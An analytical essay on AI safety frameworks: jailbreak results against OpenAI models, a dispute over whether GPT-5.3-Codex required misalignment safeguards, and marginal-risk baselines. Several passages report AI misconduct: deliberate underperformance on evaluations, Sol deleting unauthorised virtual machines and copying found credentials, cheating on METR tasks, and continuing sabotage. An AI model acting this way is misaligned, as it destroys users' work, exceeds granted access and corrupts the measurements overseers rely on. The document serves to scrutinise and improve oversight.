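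Outside experts got through Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in hours, so critics of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex question whether the safeguards were strong enough. For Grok 4, outsiders could not even confirm which safeguards had been running.

### Did the safeguards improve?

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February. For GPT-5.5, released in April, it allowed only members of its trusted access program to use the model to search for software flaws at large scale or chain exploits. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that monitor patterns inside the two larger models as they generate text. If a pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

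The UK institute's results show less progress than this list of additions suggests:

| Model | Time the UK institute needed | What its jailbreaks achieved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | About 10 hours | Success on 77.8% of requests within 200 tries each | OpenAI reported no retest |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | Harmful content on every request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks with several turns | OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version |
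| GPT-5.6 | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of which worked on long tasks | OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, and the institute expected to find similar ones |

The GPT-5.5 result is worse for OpenAI than the GPT-5.3-Codex result because the jailbreak worked on all the requests and kept working over several turns. OpenAI reported that its final settings blocked every serious jailbreak its other outside testers had found and verified. Its claim that the final safeguards were stronger may be true, but the institute, which was best placed to check, could not confirm that they blocked its own jailbreak because the version it received from OpenAI had a configuration error.

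For GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, so the effort required rises rapidly if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each turn. A method that got past the safeguards on 90% of turns, for example, would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 turns without a block. This argument is sound for jailbreaks that work on one request at a time, but some of the institute's jailbreaks carried the model through long tasks, including finding flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave its abilities intact.

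The testers had advantages that a criminal would lack. OpenAI showed them the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and gave them immediate feedback on what the monitor flagged. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI had also given the institute versions of its models without certain protections and switched off some defenses during testing. Such access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so "within hours" underestimates how long an outsider would take. The times in the table also aren't a fair measure of whether the safeguards got weaker or stronger, because the institute gained experience with each model and its access may have changed.

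OpenAI's measurements for GPT-5.6 were more encouraging. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards. After further changes the figure fell to zero, though this result covers only one attack. OpenAI also said that its safeguards for Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. That figure can't show what share of real attacks the safeguards stopped, since a system that blocked more of everything, including legitimate work, would also score higher.

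Individual layers did not improve at every launch. GPT-5.4 followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy in 96.4% of test cases from real use, GPT-5.5 in 92.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 98.1%. OpenAI described GPT-5.6's reasoning monitor as comparable to GPT-5.5's. On a hard test set, the whole monitoring system caught 80.6% of risky cybersecurity content, compared with 94.8% in biology.

Refusals improved much more with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI tested the models without their monitors on jailbreak prompts designed to beat earlier models. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. On one set of high-risk biology prompts, refusals rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. Using prompts likely to beat the older models favored Astra in the comparison. But half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the model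 had not simply learned to recognize familiar attacks.

SecureBio, an outside tester, also found an improvement when it tested Astra with safeguards on, though a smaller one. Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought a safe system should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. An attacker could still get an answer to about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, although some answers would be much more dangerous than others.

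Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it got prohibited help from the model and left the model able to do the work. For cybersecurity, OpenAI checked this with a test of building exploits. That test is closer to real harm than the six sample requests used for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it is also harder to pass, so the fall from six complete jailbreaks to none is partly due to the stricter criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

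OpenAI's section on jailbreak testing for Astra includes no test by the UK institute. That is a significant gap, because the institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. If the institute tested Astra with similar access and needed weeks instead of hours to find a universal jailbreak, OpenAI would have much stronger evidence that its safeguards were sufficient.

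## Did the framework's wording require the safeguards at all?

Critics pointed out that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked full misalignment safeguards, which guard against harmful actions a model takes on its own. OpenAI denied premise 3 of the accusation, replying that its framework did not require these safeguards for this model. Much of the dispute then depended on the meaning of a few lines in a table.

### The accusation and the reply

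Within days of the model's launch, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity and that its framework requires misalignment safeguards at that level, which the company did not appear to have. The group also alleged a legal violation, because a California law in force since January requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

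OpenAI had raised the issue itself in a note in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. Readers could think that any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity required misalignment safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm without human direction. It promised to clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts.

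This defense works only if OpenAI is right about both the rule and the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the rule did not look ambiguous to him. He said OpenAI seemed to be calling it unclear instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated the plan before the release.

For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework ties misalignment safeguards to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use by its own staff. The accusation is therefore slightly off target, because a breach would have happened inside the company, perhaps before any customer had the model. The framework gives no number for "large-scale", but OpenAI's coding team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help build it, and the company was running a large system to monitor its staff's use of Codex. OpenAI did not argue in the system card that internal use was too small to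 count.

### What the framework says about misalignment

Four passages in OpenAI's April 2025 framework bear on the dispute:

| Passage | What OpenAI wrote | Role of long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, description of the risk | Together with long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks | Part of the risk |
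| High cybersecurity, list of safeguards | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Not mentioned |
| Entry on long-range autonomy as a research topic | A misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area | Unclear whether the model must have it |
| Appendix on misaligned models | Five claims that could show the risk is small enough, including that the model cannot act autonomously | Its absence is something to demonstrate |

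Under the literal reading, the list of safeguards applies as written. OpenAI included other conditions in that list, requiring misuse safeguards "for external deployment" and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, and it could have added one about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the neighboring column, which explains the risk, and the reason for a rule does not usually limit when the rule applies. For example, a swimming pool that bans glass bottles because broken glass cuts bare feet also bans them for visitors wearing shoes.

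The literal reading also makes sense as a precaution. OpenAI classed long-range autonomy as a research category, a group that includes abilities it could not yet measure rigorously. A safeguard that depended on finding such autonomy might never be required, because OpenAI had no reliable way to detect it. OpenAI did have tests for cybersecurity, so tying the safeguard to the cybersecurity threshold avoided the problem.

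OpenAI's reading is stronger than its critics acknowledged. The list of safeguards is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard answers a risk described beside it. The framework describes two risks for High cybersecurity: criminals could carry out more attacks, which explains the misuse safeguards, and a model could escape OpenAI's control, which explains the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI described the second risk as arising together with long-range autonomy. If a model lacks that autonomy, the framework gives no other reason to require misalignment safeguards at this level.

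The procedure for choosing safeguards also supports OpenAI. OpenAI's staff first identify the plausible ways the associated harm could occur in a given deployment, then choose safeguards for each. If they find no plausible way for a model to escape control, they have no safeguards to choose for that harm.

The entry on long-range autonomy gives little support to either side. Read alone, it requires a misalignment safeguards report for every model that is High in any category. OpenAI would then have had to produce these reports since July 2025, when it first treated a model as High in biology. However, the column is headed "Potential response", and some neighboring entries clearly describe what to do once a problem appears. For models that undermine their safeguards, for example, OpenAI requires protections that withstand the "discovered" ability or tendency. The report might likewise be required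 only after someone discovers long-range autonomy, but that entry does not include the word "discovered".

### Who has to show that a model lacks autonomy?

The appendix on misaligned models is the best evidence of what the rule meant. In it, OpenAI lists five claims that could show the risk is small enough: the model cannot act autonomously, it has good values, it follows instructions, reliable oversight would catch it, or its restricted access prevents harm. A developer can rely on one or more of these claims, as long as together they cover every plausible route to severe harm. OpenAI says the evidence for the autonomy claim would be evaluations showing that the model "cannot act autonomously as described in the threat model".

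Under OpenAI's February reading, this claim would have almost no use. The framework lists misalignment safeguards for High models only in cybersecurity. If that requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, no model subject to it could meet it by lacking that autonomy. The claim makes sense if the requirement covers every model rated High in cybersecurity that OpenAI's staff use widely, and a lack of autonomy is one way to meet it.

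OpenAI could correctly reply that it called the appendix illustrative and that the examples are not a binding checklist. But they still show how OpenAI expected the requirement to be met.

On this interpretation, OpenAI had to make a case in a safeguards report but did not necessarily have to build any new controls for GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework says the report should identify how severe harm could occur, give evidence that the protections work, assess the remaining risk and state notable limitations. OpenAI could have argued there that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

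The two interpretations therefore differ mainly in the burden of proof. If a lack of autonomy satisfies the requirement, OpenAI must show that the model lacks it, and uncertainty counts against wide internal use. If autonomy triggers the requirement, the company can use the model widely until someone shows that it is autonomous. The appendix supports the first, stricter interpretation, so the quality of OpenAI's evidence about autonomy matters even to a reader who thinks the list of safeguards was unclear.

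### The evidence in February 2026

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". Ten months earlier, it had committed in its framework to working toward rigorous tests for its research categories. It relied on proxies for GPT-5.3-Codex and named one, TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks in a computer's command line.

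TerminalBench is an odd choice of evidence for this conclusion. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the current version of the test, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The company did not say what score would have indicated long-range autonomy. A high score cannot rule out such autonomy, though OpenAI could argue that even a perfect score would not prove it, since the tasks are much simpler than a long attack on a real organization.

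OpenAI's cybersecurity results are also hard to reconcile with the exemption. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the cyber range suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". It treated the model as High partly because it could not rule out that the model could automate a whole cyber operation against a reasonably hardened target. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, enough actions for a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack". These abilities overlap so much that OpenAI needed to explain how it could rule out long-range autonomy but not automated cyber operations.

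A plausible explanation is that success on the cyber range, which had no active defenders, does not show that a model has all the abilities it might need to sabotage OpenAI. It might have to pursue an aim that nobody gave it, hide from people who know its environment and recover from setbacks over days or weeks. The definition also includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

Some results do suggest that the model had limited autonomy. It solved none of the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, often gave up or asked for hints on Irregular's other challenges, and failed OpenAI's scenario about evading detection tools. These failures are better evidence for OpenAI's position than a rising TerminalBench score, but the company did not mention them in its discussion of long-range autonomy.

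Low scores are also less reliable for this model because Apollo Research had caught it deliberately underperforming on some questions. For such cases, OpenAI's framework suggests using a testing method that overcomes the problem or making a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do. OpenAI did not say in its discussion of autonomy whether it had done either.

### What METR's time horizons add

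METR's estimates offer an outside check. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people take to finish each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating a model's success on the tasks to the time they take people. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

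METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It added GPT-5.3-Codex to its list on February 20, with an estimate that the news site Aigazine reported as roughly 6.5 hours. That is about 2.4 times the earlier figure and above the top of its range. The comparison is only approximate because METR has since adopted a larger set of tasks and, in March, corrected an error that had affected its measurements.

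According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon of 6.5 hours describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can act alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and models do worse on messier work. A model could therefore have a long horizon and still be unable to run a covert operation inside a company.

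But the estimate weakens any confident claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The Midas Project had made a similar point about OpenAI's previous, less advanced model, which it said already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A model can lead those benchmarks without being autonomous enough to cause severe harm, but given that lead, OpenAI needed more than a general impression to conclude that an even stronger model fell short of that level.

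METR published its estimate two weeks after launch, so OpenAI could not have cited it then, but OpenAI could have arranged an earlier one. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it tends to prioritize evaluations used to assess risks from autonomy. METR had already studied GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's cooperation and judged it a low-risk improvement with respect to automated AI research and self-replicating models, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Because the estimated horizon has jumped since then, it is unsafe to extend that judgment to GPT-5.3-Codex.

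### No evidence of autonomy

OpenAI applied different standards to cybersecurity and autonomy. In cybersecurity, it could not rule out that the model had High capability, so it added misuse safeguards. For autonomy, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability, so it treated the misalignment safeguards as unnecessary.

Finding no evidence of an ability is more reassuring if the tests were likely to detect it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having long-range autonomy, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests detect the ability in 95% of models that have it, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they detect it in only 30%, the chance falls only to about 15%. OpenAI never estimated how good its proxies were, but it said they were not robust, so they were probably closer to the 30% case.

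The judgment of OpenAI's experts is some evidence, since they had watched the model at work. Their agreement still does not amount to the evaluations that the appendix describes. GPT-5.3-Codex may well have lacked long-range autonomy in February, but OpenAI had not shown this.

### Monitoring after the fact

OpenAI could not argue instead that the safeguards were already in place. It had begun monitoring its staff's use of its models about five months before the launch, and the system now covered all internal Codex use that ran through standard software. But the monitor reviewed the model's actions after they happened. OpenAI admitted that the monitor therefore did not prevent harm, or stop a model from undermining other safeguards, in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report".

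This admission was candid and arguably strict, because the appendix to OpenAI's framework lists later review of logged actions as one possible safeguard, alongside monitors that can stop an agent and systems that require human approval. OpenAI could have tried to defend its monitoring on that basis. After the admission, its defense of GPT-5.3-Codex depends on the claim that the framework did not require these safeguards.

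OpenAI might have met the requirement in another way. It said the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, and Apollo had found low, though not zero, rates of covert deception. Codex also runs without network access by default, although users can change that. OpenAI could have presented such evidence in a report, along with the limits on what the model could access inside the company. If that would have been enough to comply, a breach would be less alarming but harder to excuse.

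### How the explanation changed in later system cards

OpenAI kept treating its main new models as High in cybersecurity, so the question about misalignment safeguards returned with each release. Its published explanation got shorter:

| System card | Autonomy and internal use | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Describes the danger, the planned work and the ambiguous wording; reports no evidence of long-range autonomy | Proxy tests and monitoring of internal use |
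| GPT-5.4 (March) | Repeats the danger and the conclusion, but not the note about wording | Limited coherence and persistence seen in GPT-5.3-Codex |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Gives the conclusion in a single paragraph | The model seems slightly more misaligned in most categories, with no sign of severe misalignment |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | Has no separate section on the subject | Serious unauthorized actions are more frequent in simulated internal use, but still rare |

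The observations in the GPT-5.4 card were better evidence than TerminalBench alone. OpenAI wrote that models such as GPT-5.3-Codex had shown "limited coherence and goal sustenance" in daily internal use, meaning they had trouble staying consistent and keeping to a goal. A model with that weakness would struggle to carry out a long act of sabotage. But OpenAI observed this weakness in GPT-5.3-Codex and used it to support a conclusion about GPT-5.4.

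GPT-5.4 did better than its predecessor on CyScenarioBench, which Irregular interpreted as greater ability to plan, make decisions and recover over long operations. Other results were more favorable to OpenAI. GPT-5.4 scored 0.74 on Apollo's sabotage tasks, down from 0.88, and Apollo saw no attempts to disable oversight or escape. Because the evidence was mixed, observing GPT-5.4 itself would have been more useful than observing its predecessor.

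For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cited limits it had observed in internal use and, again, TerminalBench. It reported no evidence of the misaligned tendencies or autonomy needed to sabotage research or escape. It also reported a slight increase in misalignment, which fits that conclusion if the extra misbehavior was minor. OpenAI gave no threshold for long-range autonomy in this passage, so readers still couldn't tell how far below it GPT-5.5 was.

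GPT-5.6 Sol was a harder case because it was more persistent. OpenAI simulated its staff using the model and graded misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or working around security controls. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, but still at a low rate. OpenAI found no level 4 cases, in which the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

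In one example from internal use, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped active processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, Sol searched hidden files for login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. OpenAI attributed the increase in such behavior partly to the model's persistence and advised users to supervise it during long tasks.

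These incidents do not show long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it. Sol was pursuing its users' goals too aggressively. The UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage when it gave Sol ordinary safety research to do. When the institute placed Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases, the same rate as GPT-5.5.

But OpenAI had cited a lack of persistence, among other qualities, in March and April. That part of its argument was weaker by July, and METR could not produce a robust time horizon for Sol because the model cheated so often. Readers most needed a clear ruling on long-range autonomy at this point, but OpenAI no longer included the section where it had previously given one. Later that month, the intrusion at Hugging Face became public and provided much more direct evidence about what OpenAI's models could do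 unaided.

OpenAI's promised clarification had not appeared by then either. The GPT-5.6 card, published on July 9, still linked to version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. OpenAI had committed to review that text at least once a year, but a review need not lead to changes, and the company announced a revision only later. Five months after the dispute began, the published list of safeguards still contained no condition about autonomy.

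### Anthropic's amendment before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic dealt with a similar problem differently. On May 14, 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, it published a new version of its policy that narrowed the standard for security against theft. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, roughly meaning employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

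Anthropic changed the wording of its policy before releasing Claude Opus 4, so a critic could not use the old wording to show that the model breached the policy. The critic could still object that Anthropic lowered its standard just before having to meet it. The change may have been reasonable, since insiders with legitimate access are very hard to stop, but outsiders had only days to examine it before the release.

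OpenAI could have done the same by adding the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its list of safeguards in January. The Midas Project would then have had a much weaker case. OpenAI's framework already had a procedure for such changes. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that California's law sets a low bar because it lets companies change their plans as needed, as long as they don't violate the plans or lie about them.

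If OpenAI had amended the framework, it would have had to tell the public that it was adding an exemption just before releasing the first model that would benefit from it. By calling the change a clarification, the company could maintain that the exemption had existed all along.

### Clarification or excuse?

A company clarifies a rule when it explains what the rule already meant, and amends it when it changes the rule from a stated date. If it instead gives the rule a new meaning and applies that meaning to something it has already done, it is excusing a breach. Outsiders may be unable to tell a clarification from an excuse, because in both cases the company says its critics misunderstood the rule.

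The timing of OpenAI's note is suspicious but doesn't prove much. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so this was the first time the rule would have burdened the company. It was also the first time anyone had to apply the rule, and people often discover unclear wording when they first apply a rule.

Records from before the release would be better evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to approve the threat models behind the thresholds, and the company may also have drafts of the framework or plans for its first model rated High in cybersecurity. The February note was a genuine clarification if those documents made the misalignment safeguards depend on a test of autonomy, but an excuse if staff had planned to have the safeguards ready for any model with that rating and ran out of time. OpenAI has not published records that would settle this.

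Until it does, the stricter reading should prevail. OpenAI wrote the framework, could have revised it at any time, and conceded that readers might take it to require the safeguards. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, for similar reasons. A public safety promise may not be a contract, but outsiders can rely on it only if its author takes responsibility for careless wording. On the stricter reading, OpenAI probably fell short of its framework, though not necessarily knowingly, because it had neither adequate misalignment safeguards nor the evaluations needed to show that the model lacked autonomy.

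OpenAI made a better case for relaxing a requirement in March, when it released a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. It had treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, but now concluded that the model had not reached that level. It cited the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage, discussed the trial's limitations, and compared the two models on four biology tests. It therefore rated GPT-5.4 mini below High, while continuing to treat its more capable models as High. Critics can dispute how much weight a small trial deserves, but OpenAI kept the same threshold and published the evidence for its new conclusion. It could have defended its autonomy exemption in the same way, by publishing a test of long-range autonomy, the score that would count as having that capability, and GPT-5.3-Codex's result.

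## Does it matter that comparable models were already public?

A developer may also argue that its release added little marginal risk because people could already get the same help elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, notes that marginal risk depends on the baseline. A developer can compare its model with human experts, tools available in an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's current one.

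Developers can point to comparable public models to argue either that their model never crossed the threshold or that it did but caused little extra harm. The first argument works only if the framework measures a model's ability against those rival models. The second can justify missing safeguards only if the framework lets the developer relax its requirements.

### Which baseline does the threshold use?

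OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a new model with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can cross it even if a rival's public model is just as capable. Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 30% with a rival's public model and 31% with the new one. The new model improves on the rival's by one percentage point, but OpenAI has to decide whether the 21-point increase over 2021 tools is meaningful. The company kept the 2021 baseline in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote to meet its legal obligations.

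OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold doesn't specify a baseline date. A model is rated High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations, so a developer could argue that its model doesn't qualify because a rival's model had already removed them. This reading is weak, because when OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it asks whether the harm would be possible without frontier AI, and again gives 2021 as an example of a baseline.

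Other companies' baselines differ:

| Policy | What the model is compared with | Can a rival's public model keep it below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (2025) | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Google, weapons and cyberattacks (2026) | A world without generative AI | No |
| Meta (2025) | A world without this particular model | Yes |
| Meta, most cyberattack scenarios (2026) | A world without frontier AI | No, except for part of the Critical level |
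| Microsoft (2025) | Current tools, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon (2025) | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Possibly |

Meta's 2025 policy shows how much a baseline can weaken a threshold. Williams and colleagues report that a model reached Meta's critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would reach that level, because the scenario could occur with either one.

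Meta changed this in April 2026 with a new policy, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is rated High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, whether or not other models could too. One of the two ways a model can be rated Critical still uses the older test, which requires that the release "uniquely enable" such a scenario. Meta still compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, mainly to anticipate risks and choose tests, and plans to publish the results.

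### What a rival's release permits

Once a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can still argue that a rival's release has made its own safeguards less useful. OpenAI's framework allows for this. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only under these conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
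- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement in the announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements after such a release. The statement sounds looser than the policy when read alone because it omits the conditions, which OpenAI listed in the next sentence.

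However, the condition about staying more protective is easy to meet. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of harmful requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective, even though the share of harmful requests getting through would rise from 1% to 49%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that one.

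This judgment would also be hard to get right, because OpenAI would have to assess a rival model's capabilities and safeguards from outside. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to do this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Some protections, such as account bans, may not show up in a few test conversations, so a company could easily underestimate its rival's safeguards and weaken its own by mistake.

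Even if OpenAI got both facts right, the overall risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. An attacker might gain from using both models, for example, by planning an operation with one and writing the code with the other.

The argument is even weaker for harmful actions that a model takes on its own. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. A rival's release would therefore have been a poor excuse for the incomplete misalignment safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. A competitor's model also doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to run its own model internally.

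Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that it would add little to the existing risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed such a change only in an extreme emergency and after consulting government authorities.

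Google has applied the argument mainly to security against theft. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions achieve much less if others do not take them. In its September 2025 framework, Google allowed weaker security for a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This is reasonable if the comparable model is free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing another, but it is less convincing if that model is kept on a company's servers, which a thief would still have to break into.

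In their October 2025 review, Williams and colleagues discussed what companies might do under these clauses but gave no example of a company formally using one. OpenAI's main defenses of GPT-5.3-Codex relied instead on the model's safeguards and the wording of the company's framework.

If OpenAI invoked its clause, outsiders should know, because the company would have to announce it. But a rival's model can also influence a release without the clause, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework attaches no special conditions to this step, beyond OpenAI's general promise to publish its reasons for major releases. A critic who wants to know whether a competitor's model lowered OpenAI's standards should therefore ask about these ordinary decisions too.

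### The European rule on comparable models

Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, a developer has fewer duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This provision applies only when the developer has no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, whereas OpenAI's clause applies when a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected.

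To serve as a reference, a model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must then show three things about its new model:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
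- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, would materially raise the risk.

A developer that shows this can skip independent outside evaluations for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip publishing a summary of its safety report and sending the AI Office the usual updates every six months. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

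Developers will mostly compare new models with other models of their own. The Code requires a developer to know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and assumes it does if it built that model. For another company's model, the assumption holds only if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's weights, which it could hardly get for a competitor's closed model. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, gave the example of a company releasing large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the others similar protections, it need not repeat all the work for them.

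The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether EU law lets developers rely on the same comparison for safeguards against misuse.

### OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model

OpenAI made its most detailed argument based on comparable public models in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are out, the developer can't monitor or ban users or withdraw the models, and users can remove the models' refusals through further training. OpenAI's researchers therefore tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

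The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to reward the larger gpt-oss model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking challenges, with a browser and a command line.

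In biology, the training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The researchers compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how behind biological weapons | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
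| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Written questions about making a biological threat | Worse | Within the noise |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Every version scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and no model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That many tries might be feasible in private, but would probably deter an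 attacker on a live network.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and other open-weight models, because the researchers gave extra training only to gpt-oss, and an attacker could train the others too.

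But the exception in the table deserves more attention than it gets in the conclusion. That test used unpublished protocols for hands-on laboratory steps, so the models could not have found the answers online. It was arguably the test closest to practical work, and gpt-oss beat its open-weight competitors on it even before the extra training.

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss was below High because it generally did no better than o3. This argument depends on o3 also being below High. That rating became harder to defend once OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which scored similarly, as High. If o3's rating is wrong, OpenAI can add filters to o3 but not to copies of gpt-oss. The later laboratory trial with novices weakly supports the release.

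The comparison with other open-weight models went out of date almost immediately. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking appeared after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the outside tests left them out. Any stronger open-weight model released since then reduces the difference that gpt-oss makes today, but does not show that releasing gpt-oss was harmless in August 2025. The developer of a later model cannot rely on OpenAI's result either. If the later model surpasses o3, its developer can no longer argue that it does no better than a model rated below High, and needs new evidence about the threshold itself.

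Each new release also raises the baseline for the next comparison. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight models could gradually reach High or Critical without any single large jump. They therefore recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Ten small steps

Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task with 2021 tools. Ten developers then release models one after another, each raising that chance by five percentage points. Each developer compares its model only with the previous one and considers the increase negligible.

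| Release | Novice's chance of success | Added since the last release | Added since 2021 |
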